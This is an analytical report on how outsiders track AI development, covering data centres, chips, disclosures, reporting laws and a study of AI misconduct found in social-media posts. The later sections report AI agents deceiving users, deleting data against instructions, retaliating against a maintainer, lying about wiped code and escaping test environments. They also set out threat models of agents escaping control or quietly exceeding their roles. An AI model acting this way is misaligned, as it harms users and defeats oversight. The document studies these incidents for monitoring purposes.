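AI companies publish less than they used to about how they build their models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the mixture of its training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out both, as well as the computing power used, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was imposing a six-month delay on papers it considered strategically important.

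The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed their questions and list of companies over that time, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but its direction agrees with the other evidence.

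OpenAI now publishes what its models produce but says little about how they work, so a count of its papers would overstate how much it discloses about them. It released 722 manuscripts in one night in October 2026. Its publication index lists six further items between 26 October and 6 November, including two benchmarks, an account of security work on Linux, and a description of how it monitors its models. Judging by their summaries, none of the six explains how OpenAI trained its models.

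Outsiders can infer little from the general silence about training, because a company with competitors would keep quiet whether or not it had made a breakthrough. A gap in one subject is better evidence, as it was for Flerov. In October, Aaronson noticed that cryptography was conspicuously missing from OpenAI's long list of results, and added that his sources said the companies had begun looking into it. He wrote this about two months before the companies acknowledged restricted findings.

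The published results also let outsiders judge a model they can't use. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow thought the released Claude was perhaps weaker at proving theorems than OpenAI's unreleased model but better at writing up the proofs. Such comparisons tend to make the unreleased model look better than it is, because a company chooses which results to show. OpenAI's 10 per cent success rate corrects for this because it also counts the failures.

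Aaronson had heard that paying customers might get the October model within a couple of months. With o1, nearly ten months passed between the first press report and the preview. Two cases do not establish a trend, and a company may never release a model it considers too dangerous.

### Unread warnings or misses?

| Event | First public evidence | Lead time | Who noticed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
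| DeepSeek market shock, January 2025 | V2 paper, May 2024 | Almost 9 months | AI researchers and China specialists | Heeded by them, unread by investors |
| o1, September 2024 | Published research from 2022, press report in November 2023 | Nearly 10 months from the report | Researchers and reporters | Heeded for the direction, not the performance |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Silver-level score, July 2024 | Almost a year | Forecasters and mathematicians | Heeded |
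| Hypothesis refuted, October 2026 | AI results of 5 and 6 October | 3 weeks, in general terms | Specialists, in general terms | Miss |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | o1 safety report, September 2024 | 22 months, in general terms | Readers of safety reports | Miss |
| UK institute's test, July 2026 | The same report | 22 months, in general terms | Readers of safety reports | Miss |

Only DeepSeek clearly supports the claim that most AI surprises follow warnings that went unread. In the other two early cases, people read the warnings and correctly predicted the direction of the advance, but were less sure of its size or method. The three misses all involve 2026 models, which seems to support the rival claim that outsiders can no longer foresee surprises because they come from internal models. But the table covers only a selection of famous events, and its last three rows are judged by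 whether there was a more specific warning than in the first three. If the question about October had been whether AI would soon overturn another major conjecture, the case would have counted as a heeded warning.

Secrecy also explains less of the October miss than it seems to. If Anthropic had published its algorithm on the day its model found it, the world would have known only ten days sooner, and before 16 October there may have been nothing to hide. The bigger change is how quickly a result can arrive. Human researchers improved the 3-SAT record over decades and published each step, so anyone could follow their progress. When a model goes from question to answer in a single run, there are no earlier steps for outsiders, or even the model's owner, to follow.

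Secrecy matters much more for findings that a company has reason to withhold. Companies disclose mathematical breakthroughs quickly because they bring prestige and a rival may publish first. Disclosing a dangerous capability or an embarrassing incident brings no prestige. The ten days for 3-SAT are therefore probably near the short end of the range and a poor guide to how long a company might keep quiet about something harmful.

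To anticipate the next result, outsiders should spend less time on each subject's literature and more on models' general abilities. The most informative public number before the refutation was OpenAI's success rate on thousands of unrelated problems. Outsiders could also measure companies' secret leads if companies routinely stated when a model found a result and how much human help it had, as Anthropic did for 3-SAT.

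## Tracking AI development through chips, data centres, staff and disclosures

An AI company can keep a result secret for months, but it can't hide the data centres it uses. The largest can draw as much power as a mid-sized city, and their builders need permits from local officials. Outsiders can also study chip sales, company accounts, job advertisements and released models. Most of this evidence concerns resources, so outsiders can estimate a developer's computing power fairly well but know much less about what its best internal model can do.

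| Source | What outsiders observe | What they infer | Error | How they could misread a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and permits | Cooling units, generators, substations | Power, then number of chips | Power usually right to within a factor of 1.4 | Crediting it with chips that another tenant uses |
| Chip sales | Makers' revenue and shipments | Total computing power | Small for the total, large for any one buyer | Counting chips still in storage |
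| Trade records | Exports and imports by value | Smuggling | Large, because customs categories are broad | Taking legal re-exports for smuggling |
| Company filings | Spending and contracts | Scale of operations | Small for the money, large for what it bought | Taking the cost of serving customers for the cost of training |
| Job advertisements and staff moves | Skills wanted, who went where | New projects | Large | Taking routine hiring for a new project |
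| Tests of released models | Scores on set tasks | Capability | Depends on the tasks and the tester's skill | Judging it by a model it has already surpassed |

### Satellite images and permits

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres. Its *Methodology* describes how analysts learn of a site from news, company announcements or social media and then look for it in satellite images. Cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

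The analysts estimate power from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. They count the cooling units and the fans on each, and estimate a unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Then:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two large fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Permits can also reveal planned buildings before satellites can photograph them.

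About 80 per cent of Epoch AI's estimates of data centre power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The worst errors come from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. A 40 per cent error would have been much harder to spot. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside, although each can hold tens of thousands of chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI has not explained in detail how to analyse the images, so other people can check its arithmetic more easily than its identification of equipment.

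Epoch AI says the database covered 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power in early December 2026. It estimates that these sites hold 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Its estimate in November 2025 was 15 per cent, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The database's total therefore rose over that year partly because analysts were covering more of the industry, and treating the whole rise as industry growth would be a mistake. The CIA may have made the same mistake when it counted Soviet computer centres.

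### From megawatts to training runs

Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, has the most computing power in the database, with 946 megawatts of IT power. The table estimates how much training the site could do in a year, assuming every chip is an Nvidia B200, which uses 1,200 watts and performs up to 5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. The estimate allows 2,088 watts per chip, which is the chip's own power multiplied by 1.74, Epoch AI's factor for the rest of the server and other computing equipment.

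| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power, within a factor of 1.4 | 676 MW | 946 MW | 1,324 MW |
| Number of chips | 324,000 | 453,000 | 634,000 |
| Operations in a year at peak speed | 5.1 × 10²⁸ | 7.1 × 10²⁸ | 1.0 × 10²⁹ |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Share of capacity spent on training | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| **Training operations in a year** | **2 × 10²⁷** | **1.1 × 10²⁸** | **3.2 × 10²⁸** |

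The central estimate of the number of chips is equivalent to about 1.14 million of Nvidia's older H100s, close to Epoch AI's figure of 1.112 million. Because both estimates use the same formulas, this agreement shows only that the simplified assumptions are close to Epoch AI's.

The high figure for training is sixteen times the low one. The power estimate and the share of peak speed each contribute a factor of two. The remaining factor of four comes from how the owner divides the site between training, serving customers and standing idle, which is a guess that better photographs would not narrow. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller than sixteenfold, because the low values are unlikely to all occur together.

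California's law on advanced AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On the central estimate, the Colossus 2 data centre could train about 100 such models a year, so no one could tell by watching the building when its owner had trained one. A developer may also spread one training run over several sites, or rent part of a site under a secret contract.

### The same chips do more each year

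Even an exact figure for computation would be a loose guide to capability. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks fell about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

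The yearly rate of decline went from about 75-fold when a performance level was new to under fivefold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found a yearly fall of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

These figures measure the price of running a finished model, so they don't apply directly to training. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits, and neither makes an existing data centre more capable. After allowing for both, *The Price of Progress* estimates the gain from better algorithms at about threefold a year.

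The difference matters when comparing countries. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, a gap of about 14-fold. If Huawei could get the whole 13-fold yearly gain, Horinger would be able to do what Colossus 2 does today after about a year. At threefold a year, this would take nearly two and a half years. Colossus 2 would also improve in that time, so the gap is much better evidence of who will reach a capability first than of whether the other will ever reach it. A government that learns of a dangerous capability at the largest site should therefore expect smaller sites to be able to run something similar within a few years at most.

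### Chips, customs records and accounts

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, and a developer can spread its chips across many small buildings that would attract little notice.

Chip makers' sales give a good idea of the total supply of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, which are chips designed by Google, in the third quarter of 2026. Shipments rose by about 65 per cent from the previous quarter, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster. Counting chips alone would therefore have missed part of the growth. Sales figures also don't show when chips enter use. Epoch AI assumes this takes about three months, but a data centre without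 power could delay it for much longer.

Smuggled chips don't appear in anyone's accounts, but they may leave traces in trade records. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, such records suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips. But Malaysia has large data centres of its own, including a 473-megawatt site in Johor, so heavy imports of AI chips are weak evidence of smuggling. Onward shipments to China are better evidence, as long as the customs category doesn't mix AI chips with ordinary electronics.

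Company accounts are more reliable than trade records, since companies and their directors can be punished for false accounts. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. If all of it went on renting chips at $2 an hour per H100 equivalent, it would pay for about 2.3 million H100 equivalents throughout the quarter, nearly three times the capacity of Anthropic's largest known site, at New Carlisle in Indiana. The $2 price is a guess, but even at $4 Anthropic would have needed chips elsewhere. The spending total doesn't show how many chips were training new models.

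### Job advertisements and staff moves

Job advertisements and hires can reveal a company's new direction early, because it usually needs specialists before it has anything to show. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI advertised for hardware engineers to work on robots. It had also hired engineers who had worked on Google's AI chips before it announced in October 2025 that it was designing chips with Broadcom. These were useful clues to OpenAI's direction, but they did not indicate how good the robots or chips would be.

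Rudolf Peierls learned a lot from German lecture lists because professors seldom left their posts in the middle of a term. AI researchers change employers often, so a single departure is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger when several people with the same unusual skill join the same company.

Staff moves within a company are harder to track from outside than new hires. Between January and September 2026, OpenAI's tally of work on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff moving over from other work, and the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. Job advertisements could have revealed only the new hires.

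### Testing released and internal models

A released model is the one product of an AI company that outsiders can examine directly. Solving a problem that was not in its training data shows that it has the ability to do so. A failure is harder to interpret because the tester may not have used the model well, as happened in tests of Gemini on the 2025 Olympiad.

Tests can also overstate what a model does in practice. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, including the two that lead its index of benchmark scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own use of AI. The forecast length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time was 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure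 and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of the gap may come from measuring different things, since tasks inside a company are messier and staff choose which ones to hand over. The gap is still a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a prediction of how a model will perform at work.

Internal models also make it harder for one country to test another's AI. According to Scher and Thiergart, the tester has to know that it has been given the right model, both sides need assurance that the test won't leak secrets, and the test has to be a good one. A tester can use a released model through the same service as everyone else, but the developer of an internal model could hand over an older or more cautious version. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test on secure hardware that can confirm that the model's code and parameters match those in use, but they doubt that existing chips could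 withstand a determined government.

For now, testers depend on the companies' cooperation for access to internal models, which satellite imagery cannot replace. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, along with private information about how the companies used them.

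### What companies disclose

Developers usually publish a *system card* with a new model, describing the model's abilities and the results of safety tests. OpenAI's system card for o1 gave early warning that agents might escape their test environments. But a system card normally appears when the model is released, so it gives no notice of a model that the company is only using internally.

Some companies now also publish broader risk reports. Anthropic's February 2026 report includes a section on AI that automates research. METR (2026) reviewed this section and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence because it had a small sample and because of how it framed the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that much of the other evidence,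 including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, was not public.

By November 2026 METR had made its own assessment of Anthropic and concluded that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) The public can't fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (O’Shei, 2026, *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*).

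OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, is the most detailed account so far of how AI changes work inside a developer. In October, agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

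The overall success rate can rise because researchers hand over easier tasks, even if the agents have not improved. Suppose agents always succeed at 80 per cent of routine tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones. If routine tasks rise from 20 to 50 per cent of what researchers hand over, the overall success rate rises from 24 to 45 per cent. The agents almost certainly did improve between March and October, but the success rate alone can't show by how much. If researchers handed over harder work as agents got better, the rate would understate the improvement. Testing agents on a fixed set of tasks every few months would avoid both errors.

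Measures of activity have a similar weakness. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI's September report did not show that 3.1 times as much agent running time produced proportionally more science. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the researchers also had more computing power.

### Reporting duties and whistleblowers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report when it releases the model. Developers with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish their safety frameworks and, every three months by default, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Few other rules cover internal models.

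Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. The definition is narrow. Most of it concerns deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so whether OpenAI had to report it would depend on the deception clause.

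The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. But the Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it covers internal models less well than the Californian law.

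Both sets of reports go to officials. California exempts incident reports and the summaries on internal use from public records requests, and will publish only anonymised annual summaries of incidents, starting in 2027. Governments therefore learn much more from these laws than open-source analysts do.

Whistleblowers can fill some of the gap. Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work, because they have a strong record and can check almost any kind of claim. Vladimir Pasechnik's account of Biopreparat gave Western governments information they could not have found in any journal. The Californian law protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their managers. It does not give the same protection to employees who talk to a newspaper,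 or to an engineer who comes across a danger outside her own job. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

### Objections to more disclosure

Companies that choose their own measures tend to choose flattering ones. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify. Outside review helps. For example, METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and its public review describes what Anthropic removed. But a reviewer who needs the company's permission to read an unredacted report may not get it next time.

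Disclosures would help more if they followed a fixed schedule. OpenAI wants AI companies to publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, but it gave no date for its own next update. If the update never comes, outsiders won't know whether the figures became alarming or staff were too busy to publish them. If OpenAI had promised figures every quarter, a missing report would be evidence that something had changed, as the missing fission papers were for Flerov.

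Disclosure can also help attackers, for instance by explaining how a company monitors its agents. This risk can justify withholding technical details, but it is a poor reason to withhold results, since a developer can report that its monitoring missed 5 per cent of test attacks without saying which ones. California lets developers redact what they publish to protect security or trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Data-centre maps add less risk, since anyone can already buy the images and read the permits.

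The most serious objection is that alarming figures could speed up a race. A rival that reads that Anthropic's progress has doubled may decide it can't risk slowing down. Korolev hurried Sputnik because he held a mistaken belief about American launches, and the Americans built an atomic bomb because they feared a German one. But both fears grew where reliable information was scarce, and accurate figures can also calm people. Someone worried about Chinese computing power would learn from the Horinger estimate that the site is far behind, and Naam used OpenAI's data to argue that superintelligence is further off than many forecasts suggest. This reply fails when the accurate figure is alarming, as METR's may be. The argument for publishing it anyway is that the companies concerned already know it, and secrecy mainly keeps it from those who might restrain them.

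### A body to do the monitoring

In 2021 Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments measure and monitor AI progress instead of relying on companies' accounts. Their case is stronger now that so much evidence is confidential. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter said that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. METR, which he heads, can supply some of these facts, but it can't compel a company to cooperate.

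A public body could receive the confidential reports and compare them with open sources, much as nuclear inspectors do with a state's declarations. If a developer declared 10²⁷ training operations for a year at a site like Colossus 2, the figure would fall below even the low estimate for Colossus 2, and the body could ask how the chips had been used. But a declaration of 5 × 10²⁷ would raise no suspicion, even if the true figure were 2 × 10²⁸.

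Scher and Thiergart describe ways to narrow the range. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to check that they aren't moved. This requires access to the site but no new technology. The site could also log the jobs its chips run, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check the log. Rerunning jobs is harder because both sides would have to trust that the computers used for the check won't leak the developer's secrets.

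## Finding dangerous AI behaviour in public reports

Counting chips and testing models help outsiders estimate what an AI system could do, but users are often the first to find out how systems already in use behave. In 2026 a team in London reported that it had searched five months of social media posts and found 698 incidents in which an AI system appeared to defy its user or conceal something. Such posts are good evidence that certain kinds of misconduct happen, but much weaker evidence of how often they happen.

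### Capability and conduct

One successful demonstration proves that an AI system has a capability, but judging its behaviour requires knowing how often it does something. One agent may delete a company's database every month while a more capable agent, which could do the same, never does. Anyone monitoring behaviour therefore needs to know both the number of incidents and how much people used the system.

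Drug regulators face the same problem with medicines already on sale. Britain's Yellow Card scheme lets patients report suspected side effects themselves. Nobody can verify every report, but a cluster of similar ones is a reason to investigate.

Collections of AI incidents already existed, but they draw heavily on news stories. The OECD runs a monitor of AI's negative outcomes. The AI Incident Database's front page includes the case of a Californian police officer who reportedly misused a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. The news seldom covers cases where an AI agent itself misbehaves with minor consequences, such as ignoring an instruction and wasting a few hours of a programmer's time.

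### "Scheming in the wild"

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for such cases in users' own posts. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the UK AI Security Institute funded the project. They define *scheming* as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the user or developer intended. They count a case as an incident if it involves either a departure from those intentions or concealment, so not all of the 698 incidents are scheming.

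The team searched only X, formerly Twitter, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. It used over 1,000 keywords and collected only posts with an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation.

| Stage | What the team kept | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Posts mentioning AI together with a sign of misconduct or alarm | 3,391,950 |
| First filter | Posts that a cheap language model did not rule out | 183,420 |
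| Grading | Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Merging | Separate incidents, after combining reports of the same event | 698 |

To score 5, an incident needs clear evidence, in a transcript or screenshot, of behaviour better explained by scheming, or something close to it, than by ordinary error. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. The team looked into the background of some cases but did not confirm most of them with the people involved.

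In one incident, the chatbot Grok spent months telling a user about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist. In another, a coding agent destroyed a live system holding two and a half years of students' work. Most of the harm was minor or reversible. The more severe cases are hard to attribute to scheming, because an agent can also delete a database by misunderstanding an instruction.

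To check the grading, two human reviewers scored 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude agreed with their consensus at 0.77. This is encouraging, but the team chose the 52 posts to cover every kind of conduct it had identified, whereas only about one in 200 screened posts passed in the full collection. If Claude wrongly passed just 1 in 500 of the unsuitable posts, about 366 of the 895 that passed would be unsuitable, and a test on 52 posts can't detect an error rate that low.

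Merging duplicates made a large difference. One case, in which an agent deleted hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop, accounted for 112 posts. But the team still counted some events more than once. It treated five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents, although two were later reports of events already in the group and one was a round-up of several products' failures. One of those events, the deletion of a company database, appears to be the one *Fortune* reported in July 2025, before the study period began.

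### One report, from post to finding

The incident that scored 8 happened in February 2026. An AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a software library that people download about 130 million times a month. After Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of "gatekeeping" and prejudice. Shaffer Shane and colleagues took some of the steps below, and a full investigation would take all of them:

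1. Save the evidence before anyone edits or deletes it. Here that means the proposed change, the rejection, the blog post and Shambaugh's own account, each with its web address and the time of copying.
2. Trace the reports to their source. Six posts on X described the affair, and the researchers correctly counted them as one incident.
3. Ask for logs. The agent's owner published its system prompt, the standing instructions it worked under, and these did not explicitly call for such an attack. A complete log would be better evidence, because an owner can edit a prompt before publishing it or type further instructions later.
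4. Try to reproduce the conduct. Analysts could give the same model the same prompt and have a mock project reject its work. If it retaliated in several of 100 trials, the owner's account would become more credible. If it never did, that would prove less, because an agent that retaliates 3 per cent of the time would still behave well in all 100 trials about once in 20 attempts.
5. Consider the other explanations. The system prompt makes a user instruction less likely but does not exclude one. A software fault might delete a folder, but it would hardly write an article about a named person. A hoax is more plausible, since the owner could have written the post and blamed the agent.
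6. Assign confidence to each claim separately. It is almost certain that the post appeared after the rejection, and probable that the agent wrote it without a direct order. The evidence that the agent had a hidden aim is weak, because it made its attack in public.

A single score out of 9 hides these differences. The study's top-scoring incident, which scored 8, is a strong case of an agent acting against its owner's intentions but a poor example of concealment. A regulator would learn more from three short judgements than from that score.

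### Why the count went up

The study found 65 incidents in its first 32 days and 319 in its last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so the growth of online discussion does not explain the whole rise. In the study's statistical model, incidents grew by about 47 per cent a month, or roughly 27 per cent after allowing for the volume of both kinds of post.

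These comparisons account for how much people talked about AI but not for how much they used it, and several new agents came out during those months. If people used agents three times as much by March, and were 1.6 times as likely to post a screenshot when they saw misconduct, the count would rise 4.8-fold with no change in how the systems behaved. The paper acknowledges that wider use or changes in reporting could explain the rise. Only the companies know how many sessions their agents run, so only they could turn the counts into rates.

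The project continues as the Loss of Control Observatory, which still relies on users' posts on X, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports 158 incidents in June and 306 in July. July's count was about the same as that of the original study's last month, and June's was about half that. Had incidents kept growing by 47 per cent a month, July would have had about 2,000. Press reports nevertheless called July a record, so the Observatory may have changed its method or revised its earlier counts.

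### Fabricated posts and conduct no user sees

Anyone can fake a screenshot in a few minutes. The researchers told the grading model to reject jokes, advertising and posts without a transcript, and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. These rules remove careless fakes, but a careful fake still looks like good evidence. A link to a conversation on the chatbot company's own site is much harder to forge, though it may not show any standing instructions the user gave the chatbot beforehand.

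Confessions need similar caution. In several of the study's examples, a chatbot admitted to lying or having a hidden motive after its user confronted it. Chatbots often agree with accusations whether or not they are true, so an admission is only a little more likely when the accusation is true than when it is false. If an agent said it had saved a file, the file's absence is far better evidence than an admission.

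Missing reports are a bigger problem than false ones. Programmers are common on X, but hospital staff who use AI may never post about it, and many companies forbid employees to share transcripts. Users also can't report deceptions they don't notice, so the method finds mostly failed deceptions. A falling count could mean that systems had become more honest or that users had become worse at noticing deception.

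Posts also can't cover a model that only its developer uses. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal evaluation, as Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) note in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, so no customer had a transcript to publish. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*, cites a September Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. The Observatory's running total in August was 1,664. The two figures use different definitions, so comparing them doesn't show what share of incidents outsiders catch, but the companies clearly have far more cases to study. The Observatory has called on them to monitor and disclose serious incidents, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026).

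### Other signs to look for

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve kinds of evidence, including users' posts, for detecting *loss of control*, meaning AI systems acting beyond their operators' ability to direct or stop them. The paper took twelve weeks and drew on a literature review and interviews with 14 specialists. It is unrelated to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's trade-data project of the same name.

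They describe two threats. In the first, an agent escapes its developer and gathers computing power and money. In the second, an institution gives an agent legitimate access and the agent gradually exceeds its role. Their example of the second is a defence ministry's logistics system that starts rerouting supplies on its own judgement, giving its supervisors plausible reasons, until a front-line unit runs short. They want monitors to concentrate on the second threat for now, because current systems already have the abilities it requires.

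The table gives their ratings for half of the proposed signs.

| Sign | How feasible to detect | Value if found |
|---|---|---|
| Users' transcripts of defiance or manipulation | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that run advanced models | Medium | High |
| A system copying itself or making unexpected outside connections | Low | High |
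| Procurement, budget and regulatory records | High | Medium |
| Activity that continues without human-like breaks | Medium | Low |

Only the first of these has had a large-scale trial, in the London study. The two threat models are hypothetical, and the ratings are judgements by Bollinger and colleagues, who say that nobody has validated their framework against real incidents. Their high rating for transcripts is not fully independent support for the London study, because that study's lead author, Tommy Shaffer Shane, was their expert adviser.

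The network-traffic proposal relies on agents having to send requests to the few companies that can run the most advanced models. One interviewee called monitoring this traffic the most reliable method available. But members of the public can't lawfully watch other people's network traffic, so this is not open-source intelligence in the ordinary sense. The method would also have to distinguish agents' requests from those that ordinary programmers send all day.

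The authors also call for baselines, which are records of how a system normally behaves. Monitors would start keeping them when an institution first deploys the system. If a purchasing agent has always sent about 40 per cent of orders to one supplier and the share climbs to 70, someone should ask why. An inspector who saw only the 70 per cent would notice nothing odd. Some of the records needed for public bodies are already open and go back decades. No one has tested whether analysts could spot an AI's influence in them, and a supplier's share also changes when prices do. A security engineer told the authors that years of attempts to flag unusual computer activity automatically had "never really succeeded", and that descriptions of known threats had worked better.

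Their advice on company statements is easier to adopt. They recommend treating a developer's safety report as a claim by an interested party, which may be accurate but needs independent evidence. This applies to alarming claims as well as reassuring ones, since a story about an uncontrollable model can also advertise the model's power. They cite a social network supposedly for AI agents, where later analysis suggested that people ran or directed many of the accounts.

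### Do small incidents precede large ones?

Collecting users' reports detects harm only after it has happened, so it would help little if the first serious incident were a catastrophe. Shaffer Shane and colleagues respond that small incidents can give warning of large ones, as near misses do in aviation, but they do not test this comparison.

By March 2026, users had reported many agents that exceeded their permissions, and in July agents attacked real systems outside their tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out warning levels, in which Level 1 means signs seen only in research and Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed the summer's incidents at Level 2.

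But this sequence is weak evidence. The Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June alone, so small incidents would have preceded a large one whenever it happened. Signs also tend to appear in research first because developers test models before selling them and look harder for problems during testing. The study's scores are not a basis for estimating the odds of a disaster either, because they combine the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the conduct.

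A proper test would check whether models with more minor incidents per million sessions later have serious incidents more often, and whether the serious incidents are of the same kind as the minor ones. It would need the companies' usage figures and dated records of incidents, including those that led to nothing. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has improved more slowly than AI's capabilities. Public posts will do little to close that gap for internal models.

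Late reports can still prevent similar incidents, even if small incidents turn out not to predict larger ones. In 2025, a Replit user publicised that the company's AI agent had deleted his company's database, and the attention forced Replit to update the agent. But in December the London team logged another report of the agent wiping a user's code and lying about it.
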